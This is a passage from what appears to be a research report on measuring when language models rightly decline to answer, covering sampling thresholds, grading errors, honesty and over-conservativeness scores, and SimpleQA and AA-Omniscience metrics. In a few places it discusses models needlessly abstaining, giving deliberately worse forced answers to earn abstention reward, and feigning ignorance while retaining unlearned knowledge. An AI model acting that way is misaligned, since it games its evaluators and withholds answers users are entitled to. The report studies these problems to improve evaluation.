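The model knew 24%, 47% or 64% of the answers, depending on the threshold for counting an answer as known. Gekhman and colleagues used the 64% threshold for their two-way split, reasoning that a model that ever produces the right answer must have some association with the fact. But after fine-tuning, the model got only about one in seven of the WeaklyKnown questions right, so a user who asked one of them would usually have been better off with "I don't know".

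They acknowledge that there is no ground truth about what a model really knows, so they check whether the categories predict later behaviour. The Unknown category does, since accuracy on those questions never exceeded 3.2% in their comparison of training sets. They also tried labelling questions by asking the model how likely the correct answer was to be true. When both methods marked the same number of questions unknown, the model later answered more of the questions marked by this second method correctly, which suggests that the sampled labels were better.

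The categories are still in use. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) set aside some HighlyKnown facts before training and tested the model on them afterwards to see how many it had forgotten.

Ni and colleagues keep expected accuracy as a number. Their dataset, HonestyBench, has about 568,000 training questions. Three models each answered every question 20 times at temperature 1 and once at temperature 0, and a larger model graded the roughly 36 million answers. Ni and colleagues train each model to predict its own expected accuracy before it answers. They use squared error, so the penalty is small if a model predicts 60% when the true figure is 70%. A threshold is needed only to decide whether the model should answer.

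In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a detector of knowledge gaps on two-way labels. They sample several responses to each question and mark it answerable if their accuracy exceeds an upper threshold, and unanswerable otherwise.

### What a handful of draws can establish

Suppose a model correctly names the mayor of Viborg 70% of the time. If an evaluator samples ten answers, the chance that the question will be labeled known is 3% if all ten must be right, 95% if at least half must be, and over 99.99% if one is enough. If the model declined 100 questions like this one, about 97 of the abstentions would count as warranted under the first rule, about 5 under the second, and almost certainly none under the third.

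The table gives the chance of a "known" label for other questions.

| Expected accuracy | All ten right | At least five right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.2% | 65% |
| 30% | 0% | 15% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 62% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 3% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 99% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

With the first rule, the labels are least certain for questions the model nearly always gets right. If the model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, two separate runs of ten samples would produce different labels 45% of the time. With the last rule, the labels are least certain for questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

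The first and last rules also change meaning with the number of draws. A question with an expected accuracy of 99% has a 90% chance of passing ten draws without an error, but only a 37% chance of passing 100. Two studies that both use a threshold of 1.0 therefore use different labels if one draws ten answers and the other 100. The rule that one right answer is enough becomes looser with more draws. If each of the 170 answers in Gekhman and colleagues' procedure had a 1% chance of being right, the question would count as known 82% of the time.

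#### Sampling error

A threshold in the middle of the range works better, because more draws make the label more likely to be correct for most questions. The standard error of an estimate from n draws is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true expected accuracy. For a question the model gets right 70% of the time, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with 10 draws, 8.4 with 30 and 4.6 with 100.

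The next table shows how often an evaluator would mislabel a question with a threshold of 0.5.

| True expected accuracy | Right label | Mislabelled, 10 draws | Mislabelled, 30 draws | Mislabelled, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Unknown | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | Unknown | 37% | 18% | 3% |
| 50% | Known | 38% | 43% | 46% |
| 60% | Known | 17% | 10% | 2% |
| 70% | Known | 5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

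With ten sampled answers per question, a question the model gets right 40% of the time is mislabelled more than twice as often as one it gets right 60% of the time, because exactly five right answers out of ten count as known. Sampling more answers doesn't help with a question exactly at the threshold.

The number of errors in a whole dataset depends on how many questions lie near the threshold. Such questions seem to be common. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, 40% of the questions fell into the two middle categories, where the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

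#### Averages are more reliable than labels

An evaluator who only wants abstention precision, the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong, can skip the threshold. Its expected value is 1 minus the model's average expected accuracy on those questions. If a model declined 300 questions, sampling ten answers to each would estimate this average to within two percentage points, though many of the estimates for individual questions would be off by 15 points or more.

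For the 100 Viborg-like questions, this method gives a precision of 30%, compared with 97%, 5% and 0% for the three thresholds. But like the totals from a forced pass, it can't show which abstentions were warranted.

Training can also average out noise in the labels. Ni and colleagues found this with self-consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree with the model's answer at temperature 0. Measuring it requires no answer key. When they used self-consistency directly to separate Qwen2.5-7B's right answers from its wrong ones, it scored 0.68 with two samples per question and 0.74 with 20 (0.5 is chance). A model trained first to predict self-consistency and then on 1,000 questions with graded answers scored about 0.84 regardless of the number of samples.

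Self-consistency is a poor replacement for grading because a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. It scored 0.90 at separating right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA but only 0.55 on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

### Temperature, prompts and graders

A model's expected accuracy on a question depends on its settings, such as temperature. Suppose a question has two plausible one-word answers and the model gives the right one a probability of 60% at temperature 1. Its expected accuracy is then 60% at temperature 1, 69% at temperature 0.5 and 100% at temperature 0. If the right answer has a probability of 40% instead, the figures are 40%, 31% and 0%. Lower temperatures move expected accuracy towards 0% or 100%, so fewer questions lie near a threshold of 50%.

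The temperature used for labelling should match the one used for the replies being scored. Cheng and colleagues labelled questions at temperature 1, but tested all but one of their methods at temperature 0. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time at temperature 1, their rule will almost always label the question "unknown", but the model may well answer it correctly every time at temperature 0. Some of the 54.95% of questions they call unknown are probably like this. Abstaining on them would count as warranted, even though it would deprive users of right answers.

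The prompt can change a model's answer even when sampling isn't random. In Gekhman and colleagues' procedure, the ten answers at temperature 0 differ only because the prompts contain different examples. Changing the examples switched the model between right and wrong answers on the 23% of questions in the MaybeKnown category. One of these questions asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize. With some examples the model correctly answered Punta Gorda, and with others it answered Belmopan, the national capital.

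When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts, they marked as unknown more questions that the model later answered correctly. Sampling many answers from a single prompt can't fix this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how the model does with that prompt.

#### Grading errors add up

Occasional grading errors can have a large effect on strict labels. Suppose a model always answers a question correctly, but the grader rejects 5% of right answers at random. With ten draws and a threshold of 1.0, the question has only a 60% chance of being labeled known. If one right answer in ten is enough and the grader accepts 5% of wrong answers, a question the model never gets right has a 40% chance of being labeled known. With a threshold of 0.5, neither error would matter much.

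Cheng and colleagues cite earlier tests in which their grading method agreed with people about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions. They don't report how often it was too strict or too lenient. If it was mostly too strict, the share of questions labeled unknown is too high on both datasets.

In practice, grading errors also tend to repeat. If the answer key lists "New York City" and the model always writes "NYC", a string comparison will reject every sampled answer, and sampling more answers will not correct the label.

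### When methods disagree about what a model knows

Evaluators also use cheaper ways to judge whether a model knows an answer, called probing methods. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, tested whether such methods give stable verdicts. They compared six:

- the probability the model assigns to its answer
- the confidence it states when asked
- a classifier trained on its hidden states
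- whether it judges its own answer to be true
- whether it says it needs more information
- whether it picks an added "none of the above" option

They ran each method on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Then they made small changes to the prompts that didn't alter the questions' meaning, such as adding a typo or shuffling the answer options, and checked whether the verdicts changed.

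#### What the 40% and 7% measure

In the best-known result, shuffling the options cut agreement to around 40% for the answer-probability method with Mistral-7B on MMLU. The method still gave the same verdict before and after shuffling on 75% of the questions. The 40% is lower because it combines two stricter measures of overlap. Of the questions that the method marked as known in at least one version, it marked 72% as known in both. For questions marked as unknown, the overlap was only 28%.

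The last figure matters most for judging abstentions. Of the questions the method would have made the model decline in one version, it would have let the model answer more than two-thirds in the other.

Different methods agreed even less. On HellaSwag with Mistral-7B, the stated-confidence method and the "none of the above" method gave the same verdict on only 7% of the questions. On MMLU, they agreed on 54%.

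Two methods guessing independently at even odds would agree far more than 7% of the time, which suggests that these two were set to opposite extremes. On HellaSwag, the stated-confidence method indeed marked nearly everything as unknown, while the "none of the above" method marked nearly everything as known. Zhao and colleagues found that the procedure for choosing the stated-confidence method's threshold sometimes set it as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. When they replaced such values with 0.5, the method's overlap score after shuffling rose from 5% to 48%. The 7% figure therefore reflects badly chosen thresholds more than which questions Mistral-7B finds hard, though even the corrected overlap is low.

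#### Stable scores can hide changing labels

Zhao and colleagues also found that the F1 score for abstention barely changed when the prompts were altered. When Mistral-7B judged its own answers, F1 was 0.50 with both the original and the altered prompts. Yet the overlap score for this method after shuffling was only 46%. The method declined a different set of questions and was right about as often, so F1 alone would not show the change.

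Some methods became more consistent from the 1-billion to the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but others stayed flat or became less consistent. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is worth repeating with current ones.

None of the six methods samples many answers and grades them, so the results don't directly measure how stable expected-accuracy labels are. The study also assumes that a typo or a new order of options leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, which one could dispute. If shuffling the options makes a model switch from a right answer to a wrong one, a probe that changes its verdict may be tracking the model correctly. The MaybeKnown questions show that such switches are common. But if the verdict depends on the order of the options, it is harder to say what a model knows.

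#### Claims that a model knows an answer

A statement like "the model knows 45% of TriviaQA" means little without its conditions. For Cheng and colleagues, it means that for 45% of the questions, all ten replies sampled at temperature 1 contained the reference answer. A lower threshold would have given a higher figure from the same replies. Evaluators who report the number of draws, the threshold, the temperature, the prompts and the grader let readers see what the figure means. If they also publish the share of right answers for each question, readers can apply their own threshold.

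Some researchers define knowledge in a way that sampled answers can't measure. *Inside-Out* (2025) says a model fully knows the answer to a question if it scores every correct answer above every plausible wrong one, however the question is phrased. A model could meet that standard and still answer wrongly, because it writes one word at a time and an early word can make a wrong answer more likely.

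A researcher studying what such a model's parameters contain could reasonably say that it knows who was mayor of Viborg. But sampled answers are better evidence for deciding whether the model should have declined the question, because that depends on what it would have written.

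## When the model being judged supplies its own labels

With forced or sampled answers, the model under test provides the evidence for judging its own abstentions. This can distort the result in three ways. The labels change with the model's ability, even if it declines the same questions. Training can change the model after the labels are made. And the random draws that lead a method to abstain may also be used to label the abstention as warranted.

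### Two models that decline the same questions

Suppose two models answer the same 60 of 100 questions and decline the other 40, which an evaluator then forces both to answer.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, right (A) | 54 | 36 |
| Declined, would be right (B) | 30 | 10 |
| Answered, wrong (C) | 6 | 24 |
| Declined, would be wrong (D) | 10 | 30 |
| Abstention precision | 25% | 75% |
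| Abstention recall | 63% | 56% |
| Average precision if it declined at random | 16% | 54% |

The two models have the same 40 refusals, but the weaker one has three times the precision. These labels are correct, because refusing spared the weaker model's users 30 wrong answers and the stronger model's users only 10. But they don't show that the weaker model is three times better at recognising its limits, because most of the gap comes from how often each model is wrong. Cheng and colleagues warned against comparing rates of correct refusal across model sizes because of this problem.

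Low effort on forced answers has the same effect. If the stronger model tried less hard and got only 10 of the 40 questions right, its precision would rise from 25% to 75%, although users would see the same replies. Its total accuracy with no option to abstain would fall from 84% to 64%, so evaluators should publish that accuracy next to precision.

Asking a model whether its own abstentions were justified works even worse. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, researchers asked models whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the question was unanswerable. The models gave the second reason 94.6% to 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, the models got about 66% of the same questions right, while guessing would get 50%.

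### Replies before and after training

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest model as one that answers what it knows and admits what it doesn't. Since the researchers couldn't observe knowledge directly, they used the correctness of a model's answers as a stand-in. They judged models by comparing their replies before and after training them to decline.

Each test question falls into one of nine cells:

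| | Right before | Wrong before | Declined before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right after** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Wrong after** | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Declined after** | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Writing n₁ to n₉ for the number of questions in each cell, the scores are

prudence = (n₈ + n₉) / (n₅ + n₆ + n₈ + n₉)

over-conservativeness = n₇ / (n₁ + n₄ + n₇)

honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

Over-conservativeness is the rate of needless abstention, with the old model as the reference. Prudence resembles abstention recall, but it excludes questions the new model gets right after the old one failed (cells 2 and 3). A model that never abstains scores 0 on both and gets an honesty score of 50%.

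#### The training and its results

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b-chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, drawn from a pool with equal numbers of questions it had answered rightly and wrongly at temperature 0. They sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1 and called it known if at least one was right, which is a knowledge threshold of 0.1. They then built the training examples in several ways:

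- **Absolute** pairs each known question with a correct answer and each unknown one with an apology for not being able to answer.
- **Confidence** does the same but puts a statement of confidence before the correct answers, either as a percentage or in words.
- **Multisample** uses all ten sampled answers and replaces each wrong one with a refusal, so a question with nine right answers appears nine times with an answer and once with a refusal.

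For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on the dataset's own answers, including answers to unknown questions. The table gives results, in percent, on 9,960 TriviaQA test questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Honesty | Prudence | Over-conservativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.7 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the dataset's answers | 71.5 | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt that permits declining, no training | 64.7 | 60.6 | 33.8 | 12.5 |
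| Absolute | 71.3 | 68.9 | 47.7 | 9.9 |
| Confidence, as a percentage | 69.8 | 74.4 | 61.1 | 12.4 |
| Confidence, in words | 73.3 | 74.1 | 58.9 | 10.7 |
| Multisample | 68.9 | 75.9 | 67.7 | 15.9 |

Training worked better than the prompt alone. Multisample got the highest honesty score, but it declined about one in six of the questions the old model had answered correctly.

The Absolute method may look worse than it is because its training and test labels differ. In training, the model learns to answer a question if at least one of ten draws is right, but the test reference is a single answer at temperature 0. If the model is right in two of ten draws but wrong at temperature 0, it is trained to answer and then penalized in the test for answering.

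#### Models of different sizes

Yang and colleagues also trained the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. When trained to express confidence in words, the smallest model had a prudence of 56.04%, the middle one 58.91% and the largest 51.44%. Before training, the three had answered 31%, 26% and 15% of the questions wrong. The largest model's prudence is therefore measured on fewer and probably harder questions, so its lower score doesn't show that it is worse at identifying questions it can't answer.

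The honesty score's penalty for a needless abstention also varies between models. For the 13-billion-parameter model, abstaining on one more question that the old model got wrong raises the score at least 2.8 times as much as a needless abstention lowers it, because the old model got 2.8 times as many questions right as wrong. For the largest model, the ratio is at least 5.5. Two models with the same honesty score may therefore have quite different balances of errors and lost answers.

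### When training erases an answer

Suppose the old model could name the mayor of Viborg, but training erased the answer and the new model would name the wrong man if it tried. Declining is now its best reply, but the question falls in cell 7, so the abstention counts as over-conservative.

If the new model gives the wrong name instead, the question moves to cell 4. It still counts in the denominator of over-conservativeness but no longer in the numerator, so the model gets a higher honesty score for the false answer than it would for "I don't know".

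Yang and colleagues defined no measure for cell 4 because they wanted to keep forgetting separate from dishonesty. They use accuracy to detect forgetting, but accuracy falls by the same amount whether the new model declines a question or gets it wrong. So none of their measures rewards the new model for declining a question whose answer it has forgotten.

One of their own results shows that the honesty score can miss a severe failure. With the prompt that permits declining, Qwen-Chat-7B stopped giving valid replies and its accuracy fell from 44.43% to 1.46%, but its honesty score stayed at 50.00%.

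#### How often this happens

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model lose correct answers. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 easy questions that the original model had answered correctly. After fine-tuning on TriviaQA's own answers, the model got 12.3% of the questions wrong and declined none. If it had instead declined exactly those questions, its over-conservativeness would have been 12.3%, even though every abstention would have prevented an error.

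Not all of that drop is due to training. The untrained model also lost 3.2 points on the same questions when given a prompt that permits declining, and refusals accounted for about half of that loss. The models trained to decline kept at least 95.9% accuracy, so forgetting may be a smaller problem for them.

The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals (2026)* describes training models to decline both unsafe questions and questions they can't answer. Training on safety first substantially reduced the models' knowledge, while the reverse order preserved it. Labels made from the starting model would therefore be much more out of date after safety-first training.

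Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, object to both the honesty score and Cheng and colleagues' truthful rate for this reason. They say the division into known and unknown questions should change along with the model. Their example starts with a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, and compares two trained versions of it:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
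|---|---|---|
| Old model right: now right / wrong / declined | 30 / 10 / 10 | 25 / 10 / 15 |
| Old model wrong: now right / wrong / declined | 0 / 10 / 40 | 5 / 5 / 40 |
| Total right / wrong / declined | 30 / 20 / 50 | 30 / 15 / 55 |
| Prudence | 80% | 89% |
| Over-conservativeness | 20% | 30% |
| Honesty | 80.0% | 79.4% |

Version 2 gives as many right answers as version 1 and fewer wrong ones, but its honesty score is slightly lower. It gets little credit for the five answers it gained and loses points for abstaining on five more questions the old model could answer. I think the objection is fair if the purpose is to choose which version to deploy.

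#### Does training also add answers?

Zhu and colleagues tried to measure how much a model's knowledge shifts during training. They briefly trained LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well, which should add few new facts, then retested it. Correctness rose on 69% of the 5,175 MMLU questions where it had started below 0.5.

That figure overstates how many labels would change. Correctness on MMLU was the probability the model gave the correct option, so a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 counts as an improvement, and random movement alone would produce an improvement about half the time. On TriviaQA, where correctness was the number of right answers among ten draws, 12% to 22.5% of such questions improved, depending on the amount of training. Some of those changes must also be sampling noise.

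They used these shifts to make better training data. If correctness on a question was low but rising, they left the question out instead of teaching the model to decline it. They expected this, together with a filter based on the model's certainty, to reduce needless abstention.

On MMLU, the resulting model declined 37% of the questions, compared with 15% for a model trained on the usual labels. It got 9.6% of all questions wrong, compared with 21.6%, and 53.3% right, compared with 63.9%. These totals can't show how many of the extra abstentions were needless. Finding out would require making the new model answer the questions it declined.

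### Old reference or new?

The choice of reference model matters when the old and new models differ on a question that the new model declines:

| Old model's answer | New model's forced answer | Verdict with old reference | Verdict with new reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Needless | Needless |
| Right | Wrong | Needless | Warranted |
| Wrong | Right | Warranted | Needless |
| Wrong | Wrong | Warranted | Warranted |

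The new model is the better reference for judging an abstention, because a user who gets "I don't know" would otherwise have received the new model's answer. The old model is useful for measuring what was lost in training. If it answered a question correctly and the new model can't, users have lost an answer, even though the new model is right to decline.

An evaluator can use both references by forcing the new model to answer the questions it declined. The middle rows of the table then show how many answers the model lost in training and how many it gained but learned to withhold.

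If developers reward the new model during training for abstaining whenever its current forced answer is wrong, it can earn more reward by giving worse forced answers. Developers could remove that incentive by basing the reward on the old model's labels, which are fixed, and using the new model's answers only for evaluation. The old labels would gradually go out of date, though.

#### Hidden or gone?

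Researchers who study unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, have to tell whether a model that refuses has lost the answer or is withholding it. *Unlearners Can Lie (2026)* found that fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" could make it refuse often even though it retained much of the target knowledge. The paper proposes asking a follow-up question after each refusal, then multiplying the refusal rate by the share of refusals the model maintains.

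That test can disagree with a model-relative label. If the model abandons its refusal and answers incorrectly, the refusal no longer counts as honest under the test, but the wrong answer is evidence that the model was right to decline. The evaluator has to grade the follow-up answer to tell whether the model was hiding knowledge.

### The same draws on both sides

Many abstention methods sample several answers and abstain if too few agree. Evaluators often also sample several answers to decide whether the model can answer a question. If both use the same samples, a worthless method can get a perfect score.

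Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right each time it answers any of 1,000 questions, and its wrong answers never repeat. A method draws ten answers per question and abstains if fewer than six agree. The evaluator calls a question known if at least six of ten answers are right. Since wrong answers never repeat, six answers can agree only if they are right.

With the same ten draws, the method therefore abstains on exactly the questions the evaluator calls unknown. But the questions are all equally hard, so there was nothing for the method to detect. With fresh draws for the labels, the numbers look like this:

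| | Unknown, same draws | Known, same draws | Unknown, fresh draws | Known, fresh draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 623 | 0 | 388 | 235 |
| Answered | 0 | 377 | 235 | 142 |

Abstention precision and recall are both 100% when the evaluator reuses the method's draws and 62% when it takes fresh ones. The chance of getting fewer than six right answers in ten draws is 62%, so the method abstains on 62% of the questions and the evaluator labels 62% of them unknown. Abstaining on a random 62% of the questions would also give 62% precision and recall.

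Fresh draws remove the circularity, but the labels are still noisy. If the evaluator drew 1,000 fresh answers per question and counted a question as known only if 60% of them were right, almost every question would count as unknown. Precision would then be close to 100%, but recall would still be 62%, because the method would answer 38% of the questions by luck.

The effect is smaller when questions differ in difficulty. If a third of the questions have an expected accuracy of 10%, a third 50% and a third 90%, precision and recall are about 85% with fresh draws and still 100% with the same draws. Almost all of the difference comes from the questions at 50%.

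#### Where it can occur

Ni and colleagues calculate both self-consistency and expected accuracy from the same 20 sampled answers. If the model's answer at temperature 0 is right, any sampled answer that agrees with it is also right, so the two measures should be almost identical. If each measure had its own 20 samples, the two would typically differ by more than ten percentage points on a question with an expected accuracy of 50%. Using the same samples for both therefore probably inflates the strong correlation that Ni and colleagues report somewhat.

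Their main results avoid this problem. The trained model predicts its confidence on test questions before answering, and they check the prediction against its answer at temperature 0.

Ravikumar proposes running a model repeatedly to estimate its chances of being right, being wrong or declining to answer. For models that don't abstain explicitly, he suggests deriving abstentions from the variation between sampled answers. Both steps are reasonable, but an evaluator who used the same runs for both would recreate the example above. His estimate of accuracy also counts only the runs in which the model answered, so it is undefined for a question the model always declines.

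### Remedies

#### Freezing the model that answers

If training doesn't change the model that writes the answers, labels made beforehand stay valid. Ni and colleagues freeze the original model's weights and train a small set of added parameters to predict its confidence. As long as the added parameters are switched off when the model answers, its expected accuracy on every question stays the same.

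This works when a separate predictor decides whether to release an answer, but not when a chat model has been trained to say "I don't know", because that training changes the weights that produce its answers.

A frozen reference also makes it easier to compare training methods that start from the same model. Yang and colleagues compared all their trained versions against the same original answers, so differences in over-conservativeness can't come from different labels. But the comparison is only fair if the methods erase roughly equal numbers of answers.

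#### Separating the draws

An evaluator who already has 20 answers per question can use 10 to decide whether the method abstains and 10 to label the question. This requires no extra answers, but each estimate is noisier. A separate sample for labels is better if the evaluator can generate more answers.

Separate draws can still share errors if the same grader judges both sets. Ni and colleagues used one larger model to check whether answers agreed with each other and whether they were correct. If that model treats two spellings of a name as different people, it may undercount both agreement and correct answers. Checking a sample by hand would show how common such errors are.

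#### Questions the model can't have learned

Yang and colleagues built a test set called PUQA (Prior Unknown QA) without using the model's answers. Each of its 1,000 questions asks who wrote a particular scientific paper published in 2023. They chose these questions to fall outside the model's knowledge. The questions don't mention a date, and many of the titles are easy to confuse with others. Any reply without a phrase such as "I'm not able to" counts as a hallucination.

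The original model never declined. With the prompt that permits declining, it declined 28.9% of the questions. The Absolute method raised this to 34.2%, and the other trained versions declined between 79.9% and 87.3%.

These labels don't depend on whether the model answers as well as it can or on what training erased. But PUQA has no questions about older papers familiar to the model. A model that learned to decline every "Who wrote the paper...?" question would get a perfect score, and only a matched set of questions about familiar papers would reveal the problem. The labels also go out of date, as do those for Feng and colleagues' election questions.

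#### Questions the model is sure to know

The easy questions mentioned earlier are the companion set, Prior Known QA (PKQA). Yang and colleagues had the model write simple questions with short answers on 22 topics, such as films, sport and animals. They removed near-duplicates and used ChatGPT to remove questions the model answered incorrectly.

PKQA is useful for detecting excessive caution, but its labels are also relative to a model, the old one. The old model's 100% starting accuracy comes from how the questions were selected. The questions are also easy for the model, so a low rate of needless abstention on them is weak evidence about questions it gets right only half the time.

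The published results also contain a scoring problem. On PKQA, Multisample had an over-conservativeness of 9.4% and an accuracy of 96.2%, which add up to 105.6%. The total can exceed 100% because Yang and colleagues count a reply as accurate if it contains the right answer, even if it also includes a phrase that marks it as a refusal. So at least 5.6 of the 9.4 percentage points, more than half of the "needless abstentions", must be replies that gave the user the right answer.

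#### Evidence from training data

Yang and colleagues give two reasons why an evaluator couldn't settle what a model knows by searching its training data instead of asking it questions. Models don't memorise everything they are trained on, and a model that has learned a fact may still fail to use it when someone words the question differently.

Training data is better evidence of what a model doesn't know than of what it does know. If the name of Viborg's mayor never appears in the data, the model is very unlikely to know it, though it might guess. If the name appears once, in a list of Danish officials, the model may or may not be able to produce it.

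The training data can also contain errors. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained on text that says Abraham Lincoln was the first US president. The model has learned this answer and might give it consistently, but a user would be better off if it declined. Searching the data would also require access that most developers don't give outsiders.

### Dependence that does no harm

A model-relative label depends on the model, unlike a question-based label. Yang and colleagues contrast honesty with harmlessness on this point, because the line between known and unknown questions depends on the model, while people usually draw the line between harmful and harmless replies.

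The label should describe the answer the user would have received if the model hadn't declined. It still does if it changes because the model has become more or less capable, but not if the model gave deliberately poor answers when forced to respond, or if training has changed the model since the label was made.

By this standard, it is sometimes correct to judge an abstention using the same draws that led to it. In the example with 1,000 equally hard questions, suppose the system would have released the most common of its ten answers if it had not abstained. The evaluator should then grade that answer, even though it comes from those draws. Since wrong answers never repeat in this example, the most common answer is right whenever at least two of the ten draws are right. That is true for about 98% of the 623 questions the system declined, so nearly all of its abstentions were needless.

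## Scores that count only right, wrong and declined

Most published results for deployed models come from a single run in which a grader marks each reply as right, wrong or declined. Nobody checks what the model would have answered if it hadn't said "I don't know". These results therefore give separate totals for A (right answers) and C (wrong answers), but only a combined total for B and D (abstentions). Publishers turn these totals into rates using formulas that can include an unstated decision about which abstentions were warranted.

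### SimpleQA's grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA and its three grades. It illustrates the grades with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, to which the answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Grade | Definition | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it | Weghorst |
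| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged way | Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk too |
| Not attempted | Doesn't give the full reference answer, but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

The third grade, "not attempted", covers more than abstentions. If a question asks for the day, month and year of an event and the model gives only the right year, its reply fits the definition of that grade. *Cortex* (2026), which also tests models on SimpleQA, uses a reworded grading prompt that counts incomplete answers as incorrect, so the same reply could be an abstention in one paper and an error in the other.

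Wei and colleagues kept only SimpleQA questions for which two people had independently found the same answer, so under a question-based label hardly any abstention on it is warranted. They don't use that label. They say an ideal model would not attempt a question when it isn't confident it knows the answer, but the three grades can't show whether a model did so.

In their results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 28.9% of the questions, wrong on 36.1% and declined 35.0%, while GPT-4o was right on 38.2%, wrong on 60.8% and declined 1.0%. If both models had been forced to answer every question, GPT-4o would have scored between 38.2% and 39.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 28.9% and 63.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore have known less than GPT-4o or a good deal more.

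The paper's single-number score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. It equals twice the number of right answers divided by the sum of the number of questions and the number attempted. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score of 35.0%, so it would have raised its expected score by answering any question it had declined on which its chance of being right was more than 17.5%. Wei and colleagues point out that the F-score rewards guessing, and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead.

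### The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses such a penalty in AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version. The prompt tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The benchmark also has a hallucination rate:

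hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, gives the same formula and describes the rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model "should have refused" or said it couldn't answer. The launch post, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes the rate as how often a model guesses when it lacks the required knowledge.

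The formula matches these descriptions only if the model should have declined every question it declined. In effect, the rate uses a model-relative label with B set to zero, and the only evidence that an abstention was warranted is that the model abstained.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, with no partly right answers. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. The rate stays at 40% even if the model would have got 10 of the declined questions right.

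| | Assumed by the published rate | If 10 declined answers would have been right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that called for abstention | 50 | 40 |
| Of those, answered wrongly | 20 | 20 |
| Share on which the model failed to abstain | 40% | 50% |
| Abstention recall | 60% | 50% |
| Abstention precision | 100% | 67% |

The hallucination rate equals one minus abstention recall only when abstention precision is 100%. If R is the published hallucination rate and P is abstention precision, then among the questions on which the model should have abstained, the share it answered is R / (R + P(1 − R)).

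| Published rate | Precision 100% | Precision 75% | Precision 50% | Precision 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 11% | 14% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 47% | 57% | 73% |
| 69% | 69% | 75% | 82% | 90% |

The published rate is always the lowest value the true rate could have, and it can rank two models in the wrong order. A second model with 50 right, 25 wrong and 25 declined has a published rate of 50%, which looks worse than the first model's 40%. But if the second model would have got all 25 of its declined questions wrong, and the first would have got half of its 30 declined questions right, then the second model failed to abstain on 50% of the questions where it should have, and the first failed on 57%.

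The size of the error in a published rate depends on precision, which publishers don't measure. Two estimates of precision from earlier in this report are 84%, for models after TruthRL training, and about 40%, for GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions. A published rate of 40% would become 44% with the first estimate and 63% with the second. The estimates come from different models and tests, so these figures only suggest how large the error could be. The error is smaller on very hard questions, where a model would have answered most of the questions it declined incorrectly.

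#### Right answers that raise the rate

If the model in the example answered the 10 declined questions it would have got right, it would have 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined. Users would get 10 more right answers and no more wrong ones, yet the hallucination rate would rise from 40% to 50%. A model that declined everything would have a rate of 0%.

Artificial Analysis limits this problem by publishing accuracy as well as the net score. A model that declined everything would get a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They suggest a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a whole one. By Chow's rule, answering would then raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above 33%, rather than 50%.

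The hallucination rate also counts toward the company's overall ranking of models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. In the example, the ten extra right answers would raise the index by 1 point through accuracy and lower it by half a point through the hallucination rate.

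#### Two current results

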